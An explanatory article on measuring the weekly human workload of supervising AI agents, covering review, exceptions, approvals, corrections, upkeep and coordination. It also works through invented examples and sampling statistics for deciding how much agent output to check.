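# Measuring the Human Supervision Workload of AI Agents

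## What does supervising an AI agent involve, and why count the hours?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, for example to send email or change files. Businesses use agents to book invoices, answer customers and change software, and the people who used to do this work now spend part of their week supervising the agents. They write instructions, permit or refuse certain actions, take over stuck cases, check the agents' output and correct mistakes. The *supervision workload* is the human time per week spent checking, steering, approving, repairing and maintaining AI agents.

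OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes agents from other software by whether a large language model (the text-producing AI behind chatbots) runs the workflow. In an agent, the model determines which step comes next and when the task is finished. A simple chatbot is not an agent under this definition because its model runs no workflow. This matters for supervision because an agent can act on a wrong answer, for example by making a payment, before anyone checks it, while a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody relies on it.

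*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats human attention as the scarce resource, because one person may be able to follow a single agent in detail but nobody can follow hundreds. Somebody then has to decide which work to review, and that decision takes staff time. An employer who doesn't know how much time can't tell whether an agent that saves forty hours of work a week also takes thirty hours to supervise.

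### The people around an invoice agent

The accounts department of a hypothetical wholesaler uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent opens each emailed invoice, finds the matching purchase order, records the amount in the accounting system and schedules the payment. Most invoices require no human action.

Before the agent handles its first invoice, a bookkeeper has to tell it which suppliers exist, how large a price difference it may ignore, and which accounts it may write to. This setup happens once, but suppliers change their invoice layouts and passwords expire, so someone has to keep the agent running whether it handles ten invoices a week or a thousand. *Fixed work* is the recurring upkeep that people must do however few tasks the agents handle.

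The wholesaler also requires a person's consent for any payment above $5,000. When the agent reaches such an invoice, it prepares the payment and stops. The consent is an *approval*, a person's permission that a rule requires before an agent takes a certain kind of action. The agent needs this approval even when nothing is wrong with the invoice.

Another invoice bills for 400 chairs, but the order lists 40. The agent searches for a second order, finds none and passes the case to the bookkeeper, who calls the supplier. This is an *exception*, a case that an agent or a monitoring rule sends to a person because the agent cannot or should not finish it.

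Approvals and exceptions look alike on the bookkeeper's screen, since both arrive as a request with unfinished work behind it. OpenAI lists both as triggers for human intervention, the first as high-risk actions, such as a payment or a large refund, and the second as too many failed attempts. A request is an approval if a rule set in advance would have required it even for a flawless invoice, and an exception if the case itself caused it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends setting such rules by sorting types of action, according to impact and reversibility, into those an agent may take alone, those it must report and those that need approval.

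The distinction is useful because approvals and exceptions have different causes. The wholesaler can reduce approvals immediately by raising the $5,000 limit. Exceptions fall only if the agent improves, suppliers send invoices with fewer problems, or the wholesaler lets the agent settle more cases by itself. One invoice can also require both. If the phone call confirms that the supplier delivered 400 chairs at $30 each, the $12,000 payment still needs approval, and the time spent on the call should be recorded separately from the time spent on the approval.

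At the end of the week, a second bookkeeper compares some of the finished invoices with the originals. This is *review sampling*, which means checking a chosen share of an agent's finished work. If she checks a larger share of the foreign-currency invoices because errors there are more likely or more harmful, she is using *risk-weighted sampling*. The foreign-currency invoices are then a *stratum*, a group of similar work items with its own review rate.

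She finds a freight charge in the wrong account, moves it and notes the repair in a ticket. This is a *recorded correction*, a repair entered as such in a log or ticket. A month later, a sales manager notices that an invoice charged to his department's budget belongs to another department, and he changes the code. This is a *silent correction*, a repair of an agent's work that nobody records as a repair. The accounting system may well show that he changed the code, but not that he was correcting an agent's mistake.

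Then the wholesaler adds a second agent to handle suppliers' emails. It sends out a payment date that the first agent has already changed, and a person has to sort it out. *Coordination work* is the time people spend on conflicts, duplicated work and handovers between agents. The weekly supervision workload is the sum of all these parts, each measured separately.

### What developers do when they oversee agents

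The wholesaler is made up, so it can't show where people's time really goes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people who build software about how they oversee the agents that write code for them. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted an hour on average. All participants used agents for professional work at least once a week, twelve of them daily, and thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. The researchers let each participant explain what oversight meant to them instead of defining it.

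Much of the work the researchers found happens before an agent has produced anything. They call the limits and standing instructions that a developer sets in advance "a priori control". One participant kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another described a file of base instructions that he was "constantly maintaining, improving, and iterating". In co-planning, the developer drafts a plan with the agent for a particular task, cuts the task into small pieces and sometimes writes the crucial bit of code by hand for the agent to follow. Real-time monitoring, which means watching an agent at work and stepping in, was rare. Participants talked most about post hoc review, which means checking and correcting finished output.

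Counting only the time spent reviewing output captures the most visible part of supervision but misses the preparation. It also distorts comparisons, because more planning can mean less review. Developers in the study planned carefully in order to review and repair less afterwards. If two developers each spend five hours a week on their agents, one might plan for four hours and review for one, while the other plans for one hour and reviews for four. Their workloads are equal, but a count of review hours makes the second developer's look four times as large.

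Review can take more than one pass. When a developer asks for a fix, the agent may also change other parts of the code, and two participants described having to review all the code again each time. Work that needs two fixes would then need three reviews.

Upkeep of standing instructions is fixed work, in the wholesaler's terms. Co-planning is harder to classify, since it grows with the number of tasks. For the invoice agent it is close to zero, because nobody discusses an invoice with the agent before it starts. For an agent that gets a different job every day, planning could be the largest item, and a count that omits it will be too low.

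However, the study did not measure how long each kind of work takes. Dhanorkar and colleagues also point out that the division into kinds of work partly reflects their interview questions, which covered what people do before, during and after a run. For production software, participants mostly gave agents small tasks that took about a minute or less, so there was little to monitor. Monitoring might take substantial time when an agent runs for hours. The interviews are still good evidence that preparatory oversight exists, at least among experienced developers.

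Research can also leave out setup and upkeep for legitimate reasons. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output without AI. The instructions excluded "agent overhead", such as configuring agents and managing their sessions, because that work would not exist without AI. This exclusion is right for estimating the time a person would need alone, but a count of supervision hours has to include that work.

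### Agents per person

Counting agents would be much easier than measuring any of these hours. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), which draws on a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, proposed such a measure, the "human-agent ratio". Managers would ask how many agents particular roles and tasks need, and how many people it takes to guide them. Microsoft says that too few agents per person leaves capacity idle, while too many prevents people from exercising judgement properly. The concern is sensible, but Microsoft called the right ratio task-specific and gave no method for calculating it, so the ratio is not yet a usable measure.

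Counting agents does not measure the work of supervising them, because one agent can need far more supervision than another. Suppose an agent books 600 invoices a week from regular suppliers, one in a hundred needs a repair, and each repair takes ten minutes. The repairs take one hour a week. If a second agent books 600 invoices a week from new foreign suppliers and one in ten needs the same repair, the repairs take ten hours. If a wrong payment to those suppliers were impossible to recall, the wholesaler might also want someone to check every invoice before it goes out, which would add another twenty hours at two minutes each. Real agents vary far more in risk than these two, since Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes uses ranging from email triage to cyber espionage.

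Shah (2026), in *Human-Agent Ratio*, tried to calculate how many agents a software team can supervise. The guide comes from Augment Code, a company that sells tools for running agents, and its figures are illustrative. In its examples, a product team of eight engineers could supervise three agents, while a platform team of six, which does maintenance across many codebases, could supervise fourteen, or about six times as many per engineer.

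An agent in the product team proposes eight changes a week, and each takes an hour and a quarter to review, for a total of ten hours. An agent in the platform team proposes twenty small changes a week at a quarter of an hour each, for a total of five hours, so it takes less time to supervise even though it proposes more changes. Shah adds two hours a week per agent for governance, meaning tasks such as managing permissions and keeping logs, which brings the totals to 12 hours and 7 hours.

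But 12 is less than twice 7, so this difference explains only part of the sixfold gap between the teams. The rest comes from how much time the engineers have. Under Shah's assumptions, each platform engineer has about 17 hours per week left for agents after other reviews, while each product engineer has five. The ratio of agents to people therefore depends on both how much supervision the agents need and how much time people have for it, and one cannot tell from the ratio alone which of the two has changed.

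How people count agents also matters. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) reports that the number of active agents on Microsoft 365 rose fifteenfold in a year. It counts an agent as active if, within 28 days, a user turns to it on at least one day or it completes at least one run on its own. An agent that books a thousand invoices a day therefore counts the same as one that summarised a single document three weeks ago. Supervision hours may have risen over that year, but the number of agents doesn't show by how much.

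### Minutes worked, time waited and quality

A supervision workload given in hours can be misread. It includes only the time people spend working and excludes the time an agent spends waiting for a person, which can be far longer.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that have paused for answers from the same person. One question is which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other is whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If each answer takes a minute and the person is away for an hour, the person's workload is two minutes, while the agents wait a combined total of about two hours.

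Their mathematical model puts separate prices on the interruption when a question arrives, on the human time for the answer and on every period in which the task stays unfinished. Consider an agent that has already sent its question, has no other work to do and has stopped looking for the answer itself. Its expected remaining cost, if no other agent is competing for the person, is

*η* + *w*/*a*

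where *η* is the cost of the person's answering time, *w* the cost of one period's delay and *a* the probability that the person is available in any given period. Set *η* and *w* to 1. If the person is available half the time, the total is 1 + 2 = 3. If the person is available a tenth of the time, it is 1 + 10 = 11. The delay has grown fivefold and the human work hasn't changed.

Wang and colleagues also warn against judging an agent by how many questions it asks, since an agent that asks more may still use the person's time better. In their model, an agent can keep searching after it asks a question, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer before the person replies. The person is then interrupted but spends no time answering.

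AWS cautions against approval steps that have no time limit or fallback, because agents may stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable. Time spent stalled doesn't count as supervision hours, so the total can be low even when the queue for review is long. Queues depend heavily on *utilisation*, the share of a supervisor's available time already taken by work.

Minutes and waiting times don't measure how good the supervision is. Scott Brinker (2026), who writes the marketing-technology newsletter chiefmartec, complains that people treat "human in the loop" as a yes-or-no matter. An intern who spends 15 seconds ticking a box and an expert who spends 45 minutes on a hard decision are both in the loop. The expert takes 180 times as long, and the two differ as much in expertise as in time.

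A reviewer can spend a long time on a review and still do it poorly. A participant in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought they looked fine, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go". Judged by hours alone, his review would look excellent. The *detection rate*, the share of errors in reviewed work that the reviewer notices, is a better sign of quality, but it takes evidence to show whether extra hours raise it.

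Supervision hours can even fall because an employer decides to supervise less. Wang and colleagues mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which can adjust the thresholds at which its AI customer-service agents escalate cases when staff are short. If it adjusts them so that fewer cases reach a person, the hours drop that day, whether or not the agents have improved at handling customers.

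## How do the parts add up to a weekly total?

The weekly supervision workload, *H*, is the sum of seven terms:

*H* = *R* + *E* + *A* + *C* + *S* + *F* + *K*

*R* is the time people spend on review, *E* on exceptions, *A* on approvals, *C* on recorded corrections, *S* on silent corrections, *F* on fixed work and *K* on coordination. All seven are in minutes per week, so dividing their sum by 60 gives the weekly total in hours. Each person's time counts separately, so a ten-minute meeting of three people adds 30 minutes.

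Each of the first five terms is a count multiplied by a mean time. If an agent hands 60 cases a week to people and each case takes eight minutes on average, *E* is 60 × 8 = 480 minutes. The average has to be the mean because multiplying the count by the median can give the wrong total. If nine cases take four minutes each and a tenth takes an hour, the median is four minutes, which gives a total of 40 minutes when people worked 96.

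Review needs one more factor because people read only a share of the work, and the share differs between strata. For each stratum, the number of items *n* is multiplied by the review rate *p* and the mean minutes per review *m*:

*R* = *n*₁*p*₁*m*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂*m*₂ + …

Fixed work and coordination have no natural count, so a company has to estimate their minutes directly.

Multiplying the number of tasks by the time each one takes is an old method. Kaplan and Anderson's *Time-Driven Activity-Based Costing* uses it to calculate what a company's orders and customers cost, with equations that allow some orders to take longer than others. Health services adopted it in the late 1990s. WHO's *Workload Indicators of Staffing Need (WISN) User Manual, 2nd edition* sets a standard time for each part of a health worker's job and uses those times to calculate how many staff are needed.

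### Which terms grow with volume

If the number of invoices doubles while the review rates, the share of exceptions and the mix of easy and hard invoices stay the same, *R*, *E*, *A*, *C* and *S* all double. These are strong conditions. For example, if a company reviews 100 items a week whatever the volume, its review term doesn't grow.

*F* stays the same by definition. *K* depends mainly on the number of agents and how often they touch the same records. *K* may well also rise with volume, but the example below holds it constant.

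WHO's method treats uncounted work differently. As *The cost of health workforce gaps and inequitable distribution* explains, planners first calculate the staff needed for the services they count, then multiply by an allowance for support activities, and finally add staff for duties that only some people have. The multiplier makes the estimate of support work rise in proportion to the number of patients. If the same method were applied to agents, the estimated time for renewing passwords would rise with the number of invoices.

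Planners can avoid the multiplier by measuring support work directly. For *A Comparative Analysis of Multi‐Criteria Decision‐Making Methods and Workload Indicators*, IT staff in 27 health networks recorded the type, frequency and duration of their activities for a month. Meetings and coordination formed a separate group. The researchers could then add up the recorded support time instead of relying on an allowance alone.

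A flat percentage is a cruder shortcut. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) puts the cost of supervision at 20% of the labour cost that agents avoid, or €337,808 of €1,689,038 a year in its example. This estimate would not change if a company halved its review rate. It would fall almost to zero if volume did, although somebody would still have to keep the agents running.

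### One label for every minute

The sum is correct only if no minute is counted in two terms. Review and correction are easy to double-count because the same person often does both in one sitting. Reading a sampled item is review, and changing it is correction. If a bookkeeper reads an invoice for four minutes and then spends ten minutes moving a freight charge, four minutes belong to *R* and ten to *C*.

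Exceptions and corrections can both end with a person changing a record, but only a correction starts from work the agent had finished. When the agent hands over an unfinished case, all the time a person spends finishing it is exception time, including the reading and typing. Approval time is the time a person takes to decide whether the agent may act. If the approver fixes a wrong amount before approving, the time spent fixing it is correction time.

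Some checks are both review and approval, such as when a company requires an engineer to read every code change before it goes live. In the example below, reading the change counts as review, and *A* includes only separate permissions, such as consent to alter the customer database. Another company might reasonably count the reading as approval instead, but it would have to do so every week.

A repair counts as either recorded or silent. If a sales manager writes in a time diary that he corrected an invoice and the repair also has a ticket, the minutes are already in *C*. Rewriting the standing instruction that led to the error counts as fixed work. Resolving a conflict between two agents counts as coordination, even if one of them reports the conflict as an exception.

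Repeated reviews also need a counting rule. When an engineer sends a change back and later reads the new version, the company can count two reviews of 15 minutes or one of 30, but not two of 30. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) warns of the same mistake in a similar calculation for the reviews companies do before they buy or build software. A project that returns for a second review can be counted as a new case or as extra work on the old one, but not as both.

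Canale also wants companies to allocate shared upkeep once, by a declared rule, and to keep an "unallocated" category for hours whose purpose nobody knows. Suppliers' hours also count. If an outside firm maintains the agent's link to the accounting system, its time is part of *F*, and if the firm won't say how long it spends, the figure is treated as missing, not zero. Canale reports the initial installation separately because it doesn't recur every week.

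The weekly total also depends on whether it counts the cases that arrive or the cases that people finish. In a simulation of software teams in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026), developers handle only as many design reviews and escalated problems as their remaining time allows, and the rest wait in a queue. Counting finished cases gives the hours people worked, while counting arrivals gives the hours they would have needed to keep up. Both figures are useful, but a total that mixes them measures neither the hours worked nor the hours needed.

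None of the seven terms covers the co-planning that Dhanorkar and colleagues describe. A company whose staff plan tasks with an agent should add an eighth term, the number of planned tasks times the mean planning time per task. The example leaves this term out on the assumption that the coding agent works from written requests that people would have prepared anyway.

### An invented company with three agents

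Suppose a company larger than the wholesaler runs three agents. Each week, one books 2,000 invoices, one answers 3,000 customer support tickets, and one makes 40 changes to the company's software. All the figures are invented. Each cell gives a count, the mean minutes, and the product of the two.

| Minutes per week (invented) | Invoice agent | Support agent | Coding agent | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
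| Review, *R* | 200 × 4 + 90 × 2 = 980 | 150 × 2 = 300 | 40 × 30 = 1,200 | 2,480 | 41% |
| Exceptions, *E* | 60 × 8 = 480 | 120 × 7 = 840 | 5 × 30 = 150 | 1,470 | 24% |
| Approvals, *A* | 40 × 2 = 80 | 60 × 3 = 180 | 15 × 5 = 75 | 335 | 6% |
| Recorded corrections, *C* | 15 × 10 = 150 | 20 × 8 = 160 | 10 × 30 = 300 | 610 | 10% |
| Silent corrections, *S* | 10 × 10 = 100 | 30 × 8 = 240 | 5 × 30 = 150 | 490 | 8% |
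| Fixed work, *F* | 120 | 150 | 180 | 450 | 7% |
| Coordination, *K* | | | | 180 | 3% |
| **Total** | 1,910 | 1,870 | 2,055 | **6,015** | |

A bookkeeper checks all 200 foreign-currency invoices, spending four minutes on each, and 90 of the other 1,800 (5%), spending two minutes on each. The support team reads 5% of the tickets, and engineers read every code change.

The weekly total is 6,015 minutes, or about 100 hours. Each agent takes between 31 and 34 of those hours, although the support agent handles 75 times as many items as the coding agent. Supervision takes about 37 seconds per ticket and 51 minutes per code change.

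Review is the largest term, but it is well under half of the total. Silent corrections take about eight hours. Their count is the least reliable number in the table, because the company can look up how many exceptions, approvals and recorded corrections it had, but not how many silent corrections.

### Which inputs move the total most

Doubling one input at a time shows which inputs need careful measurement. In a term such as 120 × 7, doubling the count has the same effect as doubling the minutes, so the table lists only one of them.

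| Input doubled | Added minutes | New total (hours) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes per week | 1,875 | 132 | 31% |
| Invoices per week | 1,790 | 130 | 30% |
| Tickets per week | 1,720 | 129 | 29% |
| Minutes per code review | 1,200 | 120 | 20% |
| Minutes per support exception | 840 | 114 | 14% |
| Minutes per foreign-currency check | 800 | 114 | 13% |
| Silent corrections, all agents | 490 | 108 | 8% |
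| Minutes per invoice exception | 480 | 108 | 8% |
| Fixed work, all agents | 450 | 108 | 7% |
| Coordination | 180 | 103 | 3% |
| Review rate for ordinary invoices | 180 | 103 | 3% |

Volume matters most because it multiplies five terms. If all three volumes doubled, the total would rise to 190 hours, slightly less than double, because fixed work and coordination would stay the same. The time an engineer needs to read a code change matters second most. A ten-minute error in that average shifts the total by 400 minutes, more than all the approvals take.

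The review rate for ordinary invoices has little effect on the weekly total. Checking 10% of them instead of 5% adds three hours a week, which may be worthwhile if it catches expensive mistakes. The true effect would be somewhat different, because doubling one input at a time ignores how the inputs affect each other. Reviewers who read more invoices also find more errors, which increases recorded corrections and may reduce silent ones, since fewer mistakes remain for other departments to discover.

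Canale calculates how many staff a company would need in four scenarios with the same division of cases between people and software. The company starts with 140 full-time staff who review projects by hand. The scenarios differ in how long an exception takes, how much review the ordinary cases still get, and how much rework and upkeep is needed. The staff required with agents ranges from about 44 to 169, so in the worst scenario the company needs more people than it did before. These figures are assumed, like those of the three-agent company, but they are a good reason not to infer hours from the percentage of cases that agents complete alone.

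Doubling unrealistically treats every input as equally uncertain. To get a low and a high estimate, suppose the company trusts its figures for review, exceptions, approvals and recorded corrections to within 20%. Fixed work and coordination, which people estimate from memory, might be a third lower or 50% higher. Silent corrections might be half the central figure or three times as high.

| Minutes per week (invented) | Low | Central | High |
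|---|---|---|---|
| *R* + *E* + *A* + *C* | 3,916 | 4,895 | 5,874 |
| *S* | 245 | 490 | 1,470 |
| *F* + *K* | 420 | 630 | 945 |
| **Total** | 4,581 | 6,015 | 8,289 |
| **Hours** | 76 | 100 | 138 |

Silent corrections make up only 8% of the central estimate, but they account for 980 of the 2,274 minutes between the central and high estimates. The four well-recorded terms together are ten times as large in the central estimate, yet they account for 979 minutes of that gap. The company would narrow its range more by learning about silent corrections than by timing its reviews exactly.

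The low and high totals assume that every input is wrong in the same direction. If the errors in the seven terms are independent, they partly cancel, and a common rule of thumb, taking the square root of the sum of the squared errors, gives a range of roughly 89 to 120 hours. But the errors may share a cause. For example, a company that timed all its work in a quiet week, when people had time to be thorough, could have overestimated every average.

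### What earlier calculations include

Most published calculations cover two or three of the seven terms. In *'A human reviews it' is not a plan*, Nakrani (2026) works through a day on which AI systems produce 10,200 outputs in three tiers. People review all 200 high-stakes outputs, such as financial commitments, at four minutes each. They sample 10% of the 2,000 mid-stakes outputs, such as scheduling changes, at three minutes each. They see only the exceptions among the 8,000 low-stakes outputs, such as appointment reminders. These exceptions make up 0.5% of that tier and take five minutes each.

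The tiers add up to 800 + 600 + 200 = 1,600 minutes a day, or about 27 hours. Nakrani gives the middle tier as 100 minutes instead of 600, so his total is about 1,100. He also writes that fully reviewing all 10,200 outputs would take 40,800 minutes a day and 17 reviewers. But 40,800 minutes is 680 hours, so 17 reviewers would need a 40-hour week to get through one day's outputs. His argument for tiers holds despite both errors, because the tiered plan still takes only about 4% of the time that a full review of everything would.

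The first two tiers are review and the third is exceptions. The method leaves out approvals, recorded corrections, silent corrections, fixed work and coordination. The top tier could count as approvals if nothing in it goes out before the reviewer consents, but the other four terms have no counterpart. For the company with three agents, review and exceptions come to 3,950 minutes, so the same method would give 66 hours a week and miss the other 34.

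Nakrani acknowledges some of this work in his other writing. *Review Cost Is Production Cost* adds rework, monitoring and governance to the cost of each accepted output, but it measures them in money and gives no method for finding the hours. His general equation for reviewer hours, in *Risk-Tiered Review and the Capacity Math*, is items × review rate × minutes per review ÷ 60, which is the term *R* for a single stratum. His examples there support the point about averages. With 20,000 outputs a day and a 12% review rate, giving reviewers better evidence cuts the mean review from 3.5 minutes to 1.8 and the daily load from 140 hours to 72.

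Calculations for coding agents include other terms. Shah adds review time to a weekly governance allowance per agent, which amounts to *R* + *F*. El-Ramly's (2026) cost model for software that agents write, *ACEM*, adds expected rework to review time. In his example of a simple task, review takes ten minutes, and a 15% chance of twenty minutes' rework adds three more on average. In his complex task, review takes an hour, and a 45% chance of three hours' rework adds an average of 81 minutes, so counting only review would miss more than half of the human time. El-Ramly assumed these numbers for illustration, has not yet tested the model on real projects, and does not estimate the cost of planning.

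Herbold's simulation includes a monitoring time for each supervised agent, which resembles fixed work, as well as design reviews and escalations. It has no term for corrections. It counts bug fixing as ordinary coding, which developers do in the time left after supervision. In the scenarios with the most capable and cheapest agents, bug fixing takes up a median of 88–90% of developers' coding time. Since agents write most of the new features in those teams, much of that time presumably goes into repairing agents' work. A company that counted hours this way could report modest supervision time even if its developers spent most of their time correcting agents' work.

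Canale comes closest to the full sum. In his notation, the human work left after agents take over is

*L* = *λ*{*q h*_E + (1 − *q*)*h*_R + *h*_W} + *B*

where *λ* is the number of cases, *q* the share that become exceptions, *h*_E the time per exception, *h*_R the review time per ordinary case, *h*_W the rework per case and *B* the recurring upkeep. The invoice agent's figures fit into it. Exceptions are 3% of 2,000 invoices and take eight minutes each, or 0.24 minutes per invoice across all of them. Review and approvals add 0.53 minutes per invoice, corrections of both kinds 0.125, and upkeep 120 minutes a week. The result is 2,000 × 0.895 + 120 = 1,910 minutes, the same as in the table.

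Canale's equation puts mandatory signatures and sampled checks into one term, so a manager could not use it to tell whether raising the payment limit had reduced approvals. Unrecorded repairs would belong in *h*_W, but nothing in the equation prompts anyone to look for them. The equation also has no term for conflicts between agents, although Canale's plan for a field study gives handoffs their own code in the time records. He calls a ratio that he derives from the equation an accounting identity, not an estimate of what agents do. His experiments measured how well AI models reviewed made-up projects, not anyone's hours.

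Some companies report a total without its parts. SaaStr's *Right Now Managing AI Agents Is About as Much Work* puts the time for managing five AI sales agents at 15 to 20 hours a week, or three to four hours per agent. The list of tasks for managing one such agent begins with daily quality checks of 30 to 60 minutes. Over five working days, those checks alone would take two and a half to five hours, which leaves little or no time for the prompt changes, new training materials and difficult cases on the same list. One check may cover several agents, or the total may be too low, and separate figures for each kind of work would show which.

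No published study appears to have tested the full sum, for example by comparing an estimate built from the seven terms with a log of all the time people spend on agents. This gap is consistent with Dhanorkar and colleagues' description of most work on human oversight of AI as either conceptual or confined to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. A study of developers summarised by El-Ramly comes closest to a test. The estimated size of a task explained 72% of the variation in effort, and a score that included human oversight raised this to 80%. Checking and manual correction affected effort more than the amount of code did, which suggests that an estimate should include both activities. However, the score also covered other factors, such as the complexity of the reasoning, and the study did not compare a sum of separately measured hours with the total hours people had worked.

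## How much of the agents' work should people check, and which items?

The company with three agents reads every foreign-currency invoice, every code change and 5% of everything else. Those rates are assumptions, and a real company would have to choose its own. The right choice depends on the purpose of the review, and a sample designed for one purpose can work badly for another. A company needs a random sample to estimate how often an agent is wrong, but if it wants to stop expensive errors, it should check the items most likely to contain them.

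### How many clean checks show that errors are rare

Suppose a bookkeeper checks 20 random invoices and finds nothing wrong. The agent may still make plenty of mistakes. If 10% of its invoices were wrong, she would have a 12% chance of drawing 20 good ones. Statisticians therefore calculate an upper bound, the highest error rate that is still plausible after the clean checks. At an error rate *u*, the chance of *n* clean checks in a row is (1 − *u*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

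*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. After 20 clean checks, the bound is 13.9%. Above about 30 checks, 3/*n* is a good approximation, so 100 clean checks give a bound of about 3%.

The equation also works in reverse. A company can set a tolerable error rate, the highest rate it will accept, and calculate how many items it must check without finding an error to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower.

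| Tolerable error rate | Clean checks needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 hour |
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 20 hours |

An example in PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard for audit sampling, uses almost the same sample size. With a tolerable rate of 5%, the auditor may accept the result if all 60 items are clean, but may conclude that the risk is too high if two or more are wrong. A single error raises the upper bound to nearly 8%, and a sample with one error would need 93 items to stay under 5%. Even if only 1% of invoices are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 45% chance of including at least one of them, so a company should plan for more checks than the table's minimum.

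The total number of invoices doesn't appear in the formula. The PCAOB also tells auditors that population size has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. Checking a fixed percentage of invoices is therefore a strange way to estimate an error rate. At 5%, a company with 300 invoices checks 15 and learns very little, while a company with 20,000 checks 1,000, which may be far more than it needs. If volume doubles, the time spent estimating the error rate can stay the same.

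The upper bound covers only errors that the reviewer would notice. The PCAOB warns that an auditor could examine every item and still miss a misstatement. If the bookkeeper notices 80% of errors, her bound of 13.9% becomes 13.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 17%. The company has to measure that rate separately, because it can't tell from checks where she found no errors whether she missed any.

Small samples become more useful when a company combines them over time. Twenty clean checks a week add up to 300 after 15 weeks, which lowers the bound to 1% if the agent and the mix of invoices have stayed the same. If the supplier updated the agent's model after week ten, only 100 of those checks cover the current version, and the bound is 3%.

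### Which checks prevent the largest losses

To stop expensive errors, the company can rank its strata by the loss that one minute of checking prevents on average:

*e* × *L* × *d* ÷ *m*

Here *e* is the share of items that are wrong, *L* is the loss from each error, *d* is the detection rate, and *m* is the minutes per check.

Suppose only 100 of the company's 2,000 invoices one week are in foreign currency. A bookkeeper still reads all 100, and the 5% rate gives her 95 checks for the other 1,900. Known vendors sent 1,500 of those 1,900 invoices. The agent gets 0.5% of them wrong, and each error costs $50. New vendors sent the other 400, where the agent gets 5% wrong and each error costs $200. In both groups, the bookkeeper notices 80% of the errors in the invoices she checks, and each check takes her two minutes.

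Checking an invoice from a known vendor prevents an average loss of 0.005 × $50 × 0.8 = $0.20. Checking one from a new vendor prevents 0.05 × $200 × 0.8 = $8, forty times as much. If she checks 5% of each stratum, she reads 75 invoices from known vendors and 20 from new ones, and prevents an expected loss of $15 + $160 = $175. If she instead reads 20 from known vendors and 75 from new ones, she prevents $4 + $600 = $604. Checking takes 190 minutes under either plan, but the second plan finds about two more errors a week, which adds about 20 minutes of recorded corrections.

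If the bookkeeper's time costs $40 an hour, 95 checks are too few. A two-minute check costs $1.33 and prevents an average of $8 in errors when the invoice is from a new vendor, so she should read all 400 of those invoices. The 325 extra checks would take almost 11 hours and cost $433, and repairs would take about two more hours. The extra checks would prevent another $2,600 in errors. Checks on known vendors cost more than they save. She would have to find a $50 error in about 2.7% of their invoices to cover her time.

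That 2.7% can serve as the tolerable error rate for known vendors, because below it, extra checks cost more than they save. Establishing that the rate of noticeable errors is lower would take 111 checks in a row with no error found, or six weeks at 20 a week. Prove AI, a company that makes tools for auditing AI output, argues that most accounts departments have no such figure and set the sample size by how many invoices their staff can read, though it offers no data. The ranking is most useful to a department like this, where reviewers' time is fixed in advance.

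The loss in the formula should include only what a check can still prevent. If a payment can no longer be recalled, finding the mistake saves nothing on that invoice. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar ranking, which multiplies the risk of error by its impact and by how easily someone could fix it, then divides by the cost of review. They built 720 answers from public financial and scientific data, half of them deliberately wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone caught almost as many wrong answers as the full ranking, but only about 43 of those were repairable, compared with 102 under the full ranking. The share of wrong answers left uncorrected was 88% with risk alone and 72% with the full ranking.

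However, the formula favoured wrong numbers, which are easy to correct, and in one run it selected for review none of the answers that distorted the scope of a finding. When Park and colleagues weighted the unreviewed errors by severity, the formula did worse than ranking by risk. The experiment shows that a ranking can leave a whole class of serious errors unreviewed, but not how much a real team would gain. Its repairs followed fixed rules with no people involved, and every review counted as the same amount of work.

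Some items are so important that people should check all of them, without ranking them first. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, for example because one misstatement could exceed the total amount they are willing to tolerate. The company could justify reading all its foreign-currency invoices for the same reason.

### What a targeted sample shows about the error rate

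The split that prevents $604 leaves only 20 checks for known vendors. Even if those checks find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 14%, so as many as 208 of these vendors' 1,500 invoices could be wrong. With 75 clean checks, the bound would be 3.9%.

A targeted sample also gives a misleading error rate unless the company corrects it. Suppose the bookkeeper finds four errors, all among her 75 checks on new vendors. Four out of 95 is 4.2%, but most of her checks went to the stratum where errors are common. The correct calculation multiplies each stratum's error rate by its share of all invoices:

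(1,500 ÷ 1,900) × (0 ÷ 20) + (400 ÷ 1,900) × (4 ÷ 75) = 1.1%

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same estimator for the failure rates of language models that work with code. Auditors who follow the British standard, FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), similarly project the monetary misstatements in each stratum separately and then combine them. If the bookkeeper notices 80% of errors, the estimated error rate rises from 1.1% to 1.4%, or about 27 invoices.

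Neither 75/20 nor 20/75 is the best split for estimating the overall rate. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) shows how to divide a fixed number of checks so that the estimate varies least from sample to sample. Under Neyman allocation, each stratum's share of the checks is proportional to its size times its standard deviation, *N* × *S*. For items that are either right or wrong, *S* is the square root of *e*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the stratum's error rate. *S* is largest when half the items are wrong and close to zero when almost all are right, in which case a few checks give nearly the same answer as many.

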